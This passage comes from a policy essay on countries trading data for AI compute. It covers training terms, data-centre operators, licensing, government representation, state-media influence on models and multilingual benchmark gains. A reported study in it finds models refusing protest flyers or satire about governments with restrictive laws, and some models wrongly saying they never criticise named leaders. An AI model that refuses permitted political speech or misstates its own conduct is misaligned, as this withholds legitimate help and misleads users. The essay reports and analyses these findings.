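| Government | No training by default | No training by default | No training of general models without permission |

These rules have exceptions. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a consumer who has opted out may still give the company a whole conversation to train on by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some business customers also choose to share data. A ministry that wants to keep its staff's conversations private should therefore check what the feedback buttons do as well as the main setting.

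Standard terms can also change. Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. It then asked users to choose, with the setting already switched on, and extended storage from 30 days to up to five years for those who allowed training. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that ordinary subscriptions and pay-per-use access are a poor basis for a national supply of AI, partly because a country has little room to negotiate how a company treats sensitive data or to enforce what they agree. Leicht recommends agreements between governments and developers that set conditions for the private contracts made under them.

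Such agreements would help only if people could see what they contain. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) criticises the lack of transparency about how AI systems in public services store and process people's data. It mentions the British government's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that officials call such partnerships "collaborations", not procurement. Whatever the label, citizens need to see the terms to know whether a company may train on their benefits claims.

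#### Privacy and influence pull in opposite directions

Governments often ask for a "sovereign" deployment, in which a chatbot runs on local servers and the developer may not train on the conversations. This protects citizens who ask about their debts or illnesses, but it also keeps their feedback out of the model that the rest of the world uses.

A national chatbot could collect a large number of ratings. Suppose it has a million users who each hold ten conversations a month, and users rate one conversation in a hundred. That makes 1.2 million ratings a year, about five times the number of comparisons in Meta's open collection. If the contract bars training on these ratings, none of them improve the shared model. Thousands of people may complain that the chatbot misunderstands a regional expression, and the next version may still misunderstand it.

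A government has several ways to keep some influence without handing over private conversations. It could, for example, use the feedback to tune a local version of the model. This would improve the national chatbot, but the government might have to repeat the work whenever the developer released a new model, and citizens abroad who used the ordinary product would not benefit.

It could also train a reward model on the ratings and give the developer only that model. The developer could then score new answers by local preferences without reading anyone's conversations. But the developer could keep the reward model permanently, and the model may reveal some of its training data. Like other reward models, it would also have trouble scoring kinds of answers its raters had never seen.

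The cleanest option is probably to pay a representative group of people to rate answers to invented questions. Nobody has to reveal a real illness or debt, the raters know what they are agreeing to, and the government can keep a copy of the ratings for use with other developers. This costs more than collecting thumbs-up clicks, and invented questions will miss problems that only real users run into. The government could catch some of those problems by having its own staff study complaints and write new questions about the same faults.

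### Who operates the data centre

A foreign company that runs a local data centre is subject to its home government as well as the host country's. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French business told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

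To estimate how common foreign operation is, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, including some not yet built. They recorded who ran each project or provided its cloud services. By investment value, American companies operated 48 per cent of all the projects and 56 per cent of those with reported AI uses.

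| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company or body (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | Negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

The 48 per cent is a rough figure for the American share of investment. American companies ran fewer than one in five of the world's foreign data centre projects, but those tended to be expensive. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, although a dollar buys different amounts of it in different countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and they warn that Chinese projects are probably undercounted.

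The unidentified operators make the largest difference to the American share, which is 48 per cent if none of them are American and 84 per cent if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies have about 75 per cent of the value, but this could overstate their true share. The researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies, and a famous American operator is easier to identify in a news report than a small local one.

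Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim some legal authority over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54 per cent located in the United States to 48 per cent of the remainder:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The researchers distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which also depends on the company's cooperation, international agreements and each government's power to enforce its demands. An American order to read Kenyan ratings might conflict with Kenyan law, and the company would have to decide which to break or fight in court. A local operator reduces this risk but doesn't remove foreign influence, since American-designed graphics chips were used in every AI project where the researchers could identify the chips.

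If a government trades data for a data centre and the developer's cloud partner runs the site, the developer's side controls the main thing the country receives in return. The government could ask for a reserved share of the chips, its own encryption keys and the right to appoint another operator if the company leaves. Without rights like these, it may be able to regulate the data centre but not use it.

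#### The American export package

The US government now promotes exporting data systems, chips and models together. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a programme for "full-stack" AI exports. Each package must include computing hardware, storage, cloud services and networking. It must also include data pipelines and labelling systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare or education.

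Data pipelines collect, clean and move data, and people use labelling systems to annotate data or rate answers. A country that bought the whole package could therefore depend on American companies both for the tools that gather its citizens' preferences and for the model that learns from them. If the ratings were stored in a format that only one supplier could use, switching to another model would be harder.

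The order does not require buyers to hand over national data, and it gives American companies no right to train on that data. A labelling system could be ordinary software that a ministry runs by itself. Companies that propose a package must explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, but the order does not require them to say who will own the labels. A buyer would have to settle that in its contract.

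### Licences, open data and the right to withdraw

Some communities have tried to keep control by licensing their data on their own terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of labelled Māori speech in 2018 to build speech recognition. Under its licence, which is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian and not its owner, users need permission, and the benefits should return to the Māori people. Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted to buy the data.

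This gives Te Hiku power before training, because it can refuse to license its recordings. Afterwards, it can enforce the licence most easily against a company that signed it. The licence doesn't bind a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on audio from the internet. Its paper on the model lists 1,381 hours of that audio as Māori, several times what Te Hiku gathered in its campaign. A community licence therefore protects recordings that nobody else has, but offers much less protection for a language that people also use online.

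A country that publishes its people's ratings as an open preference dataset gives up control over how they are used. In return, every developer can use them, so the country doesn't depend on the goodwill of one company. Researchers can also check who took part and retrain open models to see what the ratings change. But publication is permanent, and no developer has to use the data. A government can ask for a citation or forbid commercial use, but breaches would be hard to detect. Open publication suits ratings of invented questions far better than data taken from private conversations.

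A right to audit can make a restrictive licence more credible. An outsider can test whether a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well, but such tests are unreliable for a large model that was trained on the text only once or twice. A government could also plant invented passages in its archive and check later whether the model reproduces them, but the developer's cleaning software might remove them, and a model can learn from the archive without memorising them. Inspectors with access to the developer's records of what went into each training run would have much better evidence. They could also check whether the company still held a copy of the archive after the licence expired.

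The right to withdraw data gives a country limited control over models already trained on that data. A developer can delete its copies and stop using the dataset in future models. It can also try "unlearning", which trains an existing model to behave as if it had never seen certain material. These methods may suppress the material without fully removing it, and further training can sometimes bring it back. A promise to unlearn a national archive would be very hard to verify, because the model could have learned the same facts and grammar from other sources.

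Legal cases show that a company can be made to delete models built with disputed data, but that it is more likely to have to delete only the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had developed with its users' photographs. This was feasible because the models were small and the company was weak. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

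A government should expect a result closer to the authors' settlement. A leading developer is unlikely to agree to scrap a model because a ministry has withdrawn one-thousandth of the model's training data. A contract can set a payment for each new model that uses the data, fix damages in advance for unauthorised use, and name a court or arbitrator that both sides accept. It can also let the ministry hand over the data in parts, with each new part due only after the promised chips are running and the ministry has confirmed that it can use them.

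## Whether a government's choices stand for its population

A good contract keeps a government in control of national data, but the country's people gain a say in the model only if the government speaks for them. In May 2025 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the company's offer to countries by saying, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering", according to Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*. In practice a government does the steering. The argument that its people then get a model that suits them runs as follows:

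1. A government may speak for its people when it deals with a foreign developer.
2. The government chooses the texts, raters or rules that go to the developer.
3. The developer trains the model on them.
4. The model therefore comes to reflect the people.

### What a government can speak for

A government can bind its country to a contract whether or not anyone elected it. Zimbabwe's government promised CloudWalk its citizens' facial data without asking parliament. But ministers can have the right to sign without knowing what people think. A party that wins an election on taxes and hospitals learns little about its voters' views on other questions, such as whether a man should lend his savings to his brother.

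The word "sovereignty" can refer to the authority of a ruler or of a people. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) note in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that sovereignty belonged to the ruler in the absolute monarchies of the sixteenth century and passed to the people with the revolutions of the eighteenth. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" AI, and the label fits either meaning. A chatbot that follows a ministry's instructions is sovereign in the older sense, but it is sovereign in the newer sense only if the ministry answers to the public.

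A government's claim to speak for its population is stronger on some subjects than others. A government is the best authority on its own pension rules, and few people object when it sets the school curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes an Estonian pilot of a student version of ChatGPT that uses local curricula and teaching methods. The claim is weaker on religion and family life, where ministers have no special knowledge. It is weakest on the government's own performance, because ministers benefit from a flattering answer.

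Training also loses some of what the government intended. The developer may filter out much of the text, and pooling the ratings exaggerates whatever most raters prefer. So even a government that understood its people perfectly would get a model that only roughly resembled them.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest reported case of a government asking for a say in how a leading model answers. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* notes that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch put it among the worst countries for political rights. The UAE mainly contributes money, land and energy to its arrangements with OpenAI, so they are not a trade of data for computing power.

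#### The campus and its owners

The local partner is G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. He also runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, on a planned five-gigawatt campus.

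The campus has become a military target. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate in a video. In September Reuters reported a plan to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, but couldn't establish whether anyone had approved it (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). The campus's first phase, two buildings totalling 200 megawatts, was complete by December (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

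The UAE has also invested in OpenAI through MGX, an investment company that G42 backs. MGX bought shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The Emirati leadership is therefore OpenAI's host, customer and part-owner, which gives it far more influence than Iceland's volunteers had.

#### The reported chatbot

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 6 February that OpenAI and G42 were working on a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials confirmed that they were designing a version for the government's use. The claim about political outlook comes from unnamed sources. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The partners were still deciding the details, including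 whether to restrict content.

OpenAI would do this with post-training, which can bring out a dialect already in the model's training text. Training the model to follow a political line by the same method is technically feasible.

There has been no public sign of the political version since. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi and its companies signed four agreements with OpenAI. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models check applications against the emirate's regulations, starting with food imports. The models run on chips inside the UAE. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, also signed a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education. The other two deals cover investment analysis and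 the state oil company, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026).

Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the start of the government partnership to early 2026. News of the special ChatGPT came out at about the same time, so the two may be the same project. OpenAI may have dropped the political line or delivered it without an announcement.

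The import pilot is easy to defend because Abu Dhabi's government knows its own import rules best. A chatbot with the monarchy's political outlook would be harder to defend. UAE law makes it a crime to mock the state or its leaders online, so public support for the official line is weak evidence of what Emiratis think. Also, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and a chatbot that spoke Emirati Arabic and defended the government would suit few of the Indian engineers and Filipino nurses who live there.

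### What a user would see

OpenAI published its localisation policy on the same day as Albergotti's report. The policy allows localisation to change the language and tone of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer has to state what type of information is missing and why, and identify anything added.

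The Model Spec is looser than the localisation policy. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised that localisation would never override its more binding principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance", an exception the localisation policy doesn't repeat. Both documents limit these promises to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers.

Suppose a student asks how historians and human rights groups judge a ruler's record. A full answer would make four favourable points and two critical ones, but local law forbids the critical ones.

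| Version | What the student reads | How the student could learn of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT under the localisation policy | The four favourable points | A notice in the answer, with the type of information removed and the reason |
| ChatGPT under a broad reading of the Spec's exception | The four favourable points, perhaps more flatteringly put | A general announcement that ChatGPT adapts to local law |
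| A ministry's own assistant | The ministry's preferred account, within OpenAI's red lines | Possibly no way at all |

Even the strictest version changes the balance of the answer, because it removes all the criticism and keeps all the praise. Only the notice corrects for this. The student still wouldn't learn what the critics had written, but would have a reason to look elsewhere.

The middle row follows from OpenAI's promise in the Spec of "further transparency" when it changes a model's behaviour significantly because of local laws. OpenAI did not promise a notice in each answer, so a page on its website might be enough.

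In the last row, the ministry has most of the control. OpenAI encourages organisations to follow its rules for consumer products but doesn't require them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override, so a ministry could tell its assistant to give the official account of history. OpenAI's red lines would still forbid using the model to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life, but OpenAI would decide whether that account crossed them. The reported Emirati version belongs in this row because it was meant for the government. The ministry's control matters more if it puts that version on a public website or in schools than if only civil servants use it.

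OpenAI's policy could also frustrate a government that does represent its people. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. This contradicted the South Korean government's position and, as Yew and colleagues recount, encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. Most South Koreans probably agree with their government about the islands. Under the localisation policy, a Korean ChatGPT could explain South Korea's case in full but would still have to mention Japan's claim. The policy would deliberately keep the model from fully reflecting the population's view, which would make the model more accurate.

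### How states influence models without a deal

A government can influence a model without signing an agreement, by controlling what people publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how this happens. In a comparison of 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational. Languages differ in other ways that could matter, such as how much text they have online.

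Waight and colleagues traced how state-coordinated articles in China affect language models. They found these articles in the open web collections that developers train on, and commercial models had memorised phrases from them. When the researchers gave an open model extra pre-training on such articles, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also answered the same questions more positively in Chinese than in English.

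The extra-training experiment is better evidence than the Norwegian library study that a national corpus can change a model's politics, because it compared answers to political questions before and after the training. The audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem probably persists, since newer models can complete state-media phrases from memory substantially more often than older ones could.

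These findings undermine the assumption that a country's text reflects its population's opinions. Even if a ministry in a country with a censored press handed over its complete newspaper archive in good faith, the developer would receive mostly the government's account.

A developer who tries to filter out such material has to decide which opinions to remove. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a Latvian company's open model for European languages, explains why its developers filtered Russian text by topic. Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so Russian web pages on some subjects mostly repeat a single position. The developers were also worried about propaganda sites, such as a network of more than 190 that a French government agency exposed in 2024. Even if filtering removes the Kremlin's account of the war in Ukraine, the data still lacks what Russians would have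 written if they had been free to, and Russian voters didn't choose the developers who decided what to remove.

#### Refusals to criticise governments

Restrictive laws may also affect users outside the countries that passed them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, the researchers used seven requests about each of four targets, such as the head of state or the government, and repeated each request five times. Excluding technical failures, they collected 13,524 responses.

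The models refused 34 per cent of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick when these concerned places with restrictive laws, and 14 per cent when they concerned other places. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy.

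Each percentage is based on up to 2,000 responses, but the responses cover only five places, which differ in more than their laws. Protesting is more dangerous in Cambodia than in Chile, and a model trained to avoid putting users at risk might refuse for that reason. When models advised against joining protests in the restrictive places, they often mentioned safety and legal risk and rarely praised the government. The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause, and its results aren't evidence of a secret agreement with any government.

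The study also gives reason to doubt a model's notices about its own omissions. Some models wrote that they never criticised named leaders, then produced the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. To keep its promise of a notice in every affected answer, OpenAI would probably need a separate program to record what the legal filter removed.

#### Models from different countries

Comparisons of finished models suggest that a model's political leanings depend on both its developer and the developer's country. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models to describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured how favourable each description was. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. But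 American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models divided into those aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones. A country that chooses a foreign supplier therefore also chooses that supplier's political leanings, which may not match those of the supplier's home country.

Later researchers disagree about how much the language of a question affects a model's apparent politics. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests five models in English, Spanish and French with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. It argues that some apparent changes in ideology between model generations may come from the language of the test. It cites a study of seven open models in fourteen languages that also suggests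 language matters, and another that found very few significant differences. A ministry that tests a model's politics only in English could easily misjudge what its citizens will read in other languages.

### Two countries with the same contract

Two hypothetical countries sign identical contracts with the same developer, each supplying 10,000 ratings in exchange for a national chatbot. In both countries, 70 per cent of people speak the majority language and 30 per cent speak a minority one. In the first, the education ministry recruits raters from its own staff, and 95 per cent of these raters speak the majority language. The second selects its raters at random from the whole population.

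One question comes from a mother whose son is struggling because his school teaches only in the majority language. Answer X advises her to help him adapt. Answer Y explains how to ask for lessons in his own language. In both countries, 60 per cent of majority-language speakers prefer X, and 90 per cent of minority-language speakers prefer Y.

Among the ministry's raters, support for X is:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575

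Among raters drawn by lot, it is:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.45

Training exaggerates these majorities, so the ministry's chatbot nearly always gives X and the other nearly always gives Y, even though no rater lied and the contracts are the same. The table simplifies "nearly always" to "always" and adds a chatbot that gives X to people who ask in the majority language and Y to people who ask in the minority language.

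| Chatbot | Majority speakers who get their preferred answer | Minority speakers who do | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's raters | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Raters drawn by lot | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Drawn by lot, with a different answer for each language | 60% | 90% | 69% |

The ministry's chatbot is better aligned with the ministry, which may not want thousands of requests for lessons in another language. It also suits majority-language speakers better than the single chatbot trained on raters drawn by lot. The second chatbot is better for the population as a whole, and especially for the families the answer affects most. Giving each group a separate answer works best because neither has to accept the other's preference.

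Choosing raters by lot doesn't by itself protect a small minority. If a share m of the population speaks the minority language, overall support for X is 0.60 − 0.50m, which falls below half only when m is more than 20 per cent. With a minority of 10 per cent, support is 55 per cent, so raters chosen by lot would choose X too.

A fair sample may also contain too few people from a minority to measure their views. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the country would have about 20 people in a sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Recruiting 200 of them would cut this to about 7 points. The organisers could then give each of these raters less weight in national totals, so that the group counts only in proportion to its size.

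If raters are chosen by lot, the ministry could still choose the questions or the candidate answers. In a police state, raters might give the official view however they were chosen, so the organisers would have to keep their identities from the government. Even a perfectly representative group of raters can favour answers that are cruel to a minority most people dislike, so some limits have to hold whatever the raters choose.

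#### Peoples who don't accept the state as their representative

Some minorities object to the government deciding for them at all, so better representation in its sample wouldn't satisfy them. Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights over their own data since 1998, against the federal government's claims of authority. Their principles are ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). Yew and colleagues describe this as a refusal to cede Indigenous knowledge to the federal government or companies.

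If Canada licensed a national archive that included recordings in Cree, the contract could be legal and still breach these principles. To follow them, the developer would need agreements with both the federal government and the Cree communities concerned. This would take longer, and some communities would refuse, so a developer in a hurry might deal only with the government.

### Whether a foreign company is a better representative

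Defenders of state deals can reply that an unelected foreign company has even less right to speak for a population, since Kenyans can vote out their president but not OpenAI's board. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and OpenAI says a broad group from across the company approves updates. The company takes public feedback, but its own staff make the final decisions.

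Leaving everything to the developer isn't neutral. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models already lean towards secular and self-expressive values. An elected government that asked for models closer to its people's views would have a reasonable complaint.

A ministry doesn't have a mandate to shape a model's answers just because the developer lacks one. The two also have different reasons to distort those answers. A developer mostly wants customers and has little to gain from misleading Kenyans about their own land law, while a government has a direct interest in how the model describes its record, its opponents and its last election.

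People can also leave a company more easily than a state. According to Albergotti, OpenAI will keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE and will show a notice where the law restricts an answer. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run small open models on their phones. But a pupil can't choose another assistant if the school provides only the ministry's, and switching between companies achieves less if their models have similar leanings.

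A company that depends on a government's money is also a poor check on that government. When OpenAI was reportedly tuning a chatbot for the UAE, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion from investors, and Albergotti thought Abu Dhabi might be crucial to raising it. Executives in that position could find it hard to refuse a government's request about a chatbot's political tone, whatever their published rules say.

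No single body has to represent the population on every subject. The government could supply its laws and service rules, while an independent body could choose raters by lot for questions about values. The Oversight Board wants developers to publish and explain the government requests that affect their models, from training to release, and to tell users which country's restriction has shaped an answer. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell people in the UAE whether their government had asked for the model to follow a political line, and what OpenAI had agreed to.

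## Which populations gain from the deals

A government can represent its people faithfully and still sign a deal that does little for anyone whom AI models serve badly. The case that deals help underrepresented users has four premises:

1. The deals reach populations that models serve badly.
2. Developers use the data or feedback they receive.
3. Using it changes the models in ways those users want.
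4. The models would not have improved as much without the deals.

On the second premise, OpenAI used Icelandic text in successive models, but outsiders can't tell whether CloudWalk received face data from Zimbabwe. On the third, extra text makes a model more fluent and better informed in a language it handles badly. Ratings from a country change the model's answers but don't reliably make them more typical of that country. The other two premises depend on who signs the deals and on how fast models would improve without them.

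### Who signs, and who is badly served

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks AI projects that governments have tied to national interests and backed with substantial public money. As of June 2026 it covered 185 projects. Infrastructure such as data centres made up 59 per cent of them, models 32 per cent, and building datasets or sharing data only 9 per cent, or about 17 projects.

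Few of these trade data for compute, and CNAS doesn't count those that do separately, but its index does indicate who can get computing power. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals include both money already spent and money that governments have only announced. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative, which hopes to serve researchers at five or more institutions, has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million.

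The two biggest spenders speak languages that the best models already handle well. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's score on Global MMLU, the translated exam, is 99.6 per cent of its English score in Arabic and 99.5 per cent in Japanese, about the same as in French and German. An exam in standard Arabic is a poor guide to how well a model writes Gulf dialect, so Emiratis may still have complaints, but they are far from the world's worst-served users.

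Countries with less money can offer energy and land. Kazakhstan's agreement with Firebird, an Nvidia-backed American start-up, starts with a phase of about $5 billion, including $1 billion from the state-owned operator Kazakhtelecom. Most of the advertised $10 billion is still covered only by a memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*. Officials hope to earn $3 billion a year from exports, which means much of the computing power would serve customers abroad. The reported terms include nothing about the Kazakh language.

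Trinidad and Tobago has natural gas and sits where several undersea cables meet. It recently signed agreements that clear the way for American companies to build data centres there, according to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*. Most of its 1.5 million people speak English, the language that models handle best. Heather West, an analyst at Eurasia Group, explains in the same article that companies can train models almost anywhere with enough power, but need data centres fairly close to users to answer their questions. A training centre in Trinidad would therefore bring the island's own users nothing beyond whatever jobs and taxes it created.

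Many of the people whom models serve worst live in places with little electricity or computing capacity to offer AI developers. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah et al., 2025) describes most of Africa as a "compute desert", where public cloud computing is scarce. It cites a survey in which fewer than half of Africans had a reliable grid connection, so few governments there can promise a developer hundreds of megawatts. Even renting computing power is difficult, because cloud companies usually ask for an international bank card. Most people and small firms pay with mobile money, and only about 4 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have a credit card.

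Developers also get little feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, from ordinary use in these countries. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT usage comes from low-income countries, and 2.2 billion people worldwide are offline.

Some language communities have no government to bargain for them. Tens of millions of people in West Africa and the Sahel speak Fula, but they are not a majority in any country where they live. Nigeria's government has little reason to bargain for Fula before Hausa or Yoruba, and even less to bargain for Fula speakers in Guinea. Developing countries' data is also scattered among ministries, broadcasters and paper files, and many of their language communities are too small for a company to build a product for each.

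Two deals reached people whom AI served badly. Iceland's covered Icelandic, a language with few speakers that GPT-4 wrote with mistakes, and Zimbabwe's covered faces that recognition software often misidentified. But Zimbabweans who feared surveillance may not have wanted the software to recognise them more easily. The first premise therefore holds for a few deals, but not for those that account for most of the money.

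### How much models improve without a deal

Models have improved very quickly in some languages with little online text. The table combines Anthropic's current figures with those it published in October 2025. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 80.1 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | 89.3 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
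| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 96.7 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Haiku 3.5 did little better than guessing in Yoruba. If it scored 75 per cent on a test in English, it would have scored about 35 per cent in Yoruba, and guessing gets 25. Two years later, the small Haiku 5.5 did better in Yoruba than the large Opus 4 had. Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to an agreement with any government, but it discloses too little about its training data to rule out that one contributed.

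The older and newer figures come from different translations of the exam, so small changes between them mean little, but a rise from 46 to 87 is far too large to be explained by translation. Percentages of the English score can also make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. If Haiku 5.5 scored 88 per cent in English, its Yoruba score would be about 77 per cent, and it would make nearly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba. The small model's gap matters because a clinic in Ibadan is more likely to be able to afford it than Fable.

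OpenAI's models improved in African languages too. OpenAI reports that on translated school science questions in Amharic, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 per cent and GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, scored 42.7 per cent. Guessing would score well above 6.1 per cent, so the older model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

People who judged models' writing, which exam scores don't measure, also found large gains. For *Understand how today's LLMs perform across multiple tasks and languages*, the language services company RWS had 120 linguists assess text that models produced in eight languages. Earlier models could barely handle Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 on several tasks in it.

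Progress is much less even across a wider range of languages. The Sahara leaderboard, from the University of British Columbia's NLP group, averages scores from four groups of tasks in African languages. GPT-4.1 scored 36.0, and GPT-5, released four months later, scored 50.0. But GPT-5.1 scored 48.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.1, down from Sonnet 4's 40.8. The leader in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 55.7. Yoruba and Swahili have tens of millions of speakers and appear in the tests that developers publish. Languages without those advantages may be catching up much more slowly.

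Results in Irish are similarly uneven, even with a wealthy state supporting the language. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro in *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), published by Údarás na Gaeltachta, the agency responsible for Ireland's Irish-speaking regions. GPT-5 fell from second place to sixth within a month as newer models joined. Larger models are evidently not always better in a small language, so waiting for the next release may not help.

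Icelandic allows the most direct comparison between a developer with a deal and developers without one. Ármannsson and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them in October 2024, on 1,160 questions about Icelandic grammar and meaning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 77.2 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was second with 72.6. GPT-4 Turbo, the first model to benefit from Iceland's text according to the Icelandic government, scored 62.3, slightly below the original GPT-4's 63.3. A large effect on grammar is hard to find in these scores, though the text may have helped in ways the test missed, or made up for weaknesses elsewhere in a cheaper model.

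The fourth premise is therefore weak for languages with tens of millions of speakers, at least when users can afford the best models. It is stronger for small languages, where a developer has little commercial reason to fix a fault that nobody reports.

### National models as an alternative

A country can also build its own model. Singapore has SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages, the Indian company Sarvam builds models for Indian languages, Switzerland has Apertus, and Gulf developers have produced several Arabic models, including Jais and Falcon. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects to train such models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Other projects adapt an existing open model. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama.

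It is hard to say how these models compare with the leading ones. Their developers usually test them against other open models of similar size, which is fair to the engineers but doesn't help a ministry choose between SEA-LION and Gemini. A useful comparison would give both the same unpublished questions in Thai or Tamil and include the cost of each answer.

Ármannsson and colleagues' Icelandic test included a regional model, Sweden's GPT-SW3, which was trained on Nordic languages, including Icelandic. Its two versions scored 46.1 and 43.0 per cent. About five-sixths of the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing alone would score more than 40 per cent. Google's Gemma 2, a general model not much larger than GPT-SW3, scored 59.6 per cent. GPT-SW3 is older than most of the other models tested, so a new regional model would probably do much better. Still, the result shows that a model built for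 a region is not necessarily good at the region's languages.

A country may also want its own model to be able to inspect the model, run it without a foreign company's permission, and keep using it if that company raises prices or withdraws.

#### What it would cost Brazil and Mexico

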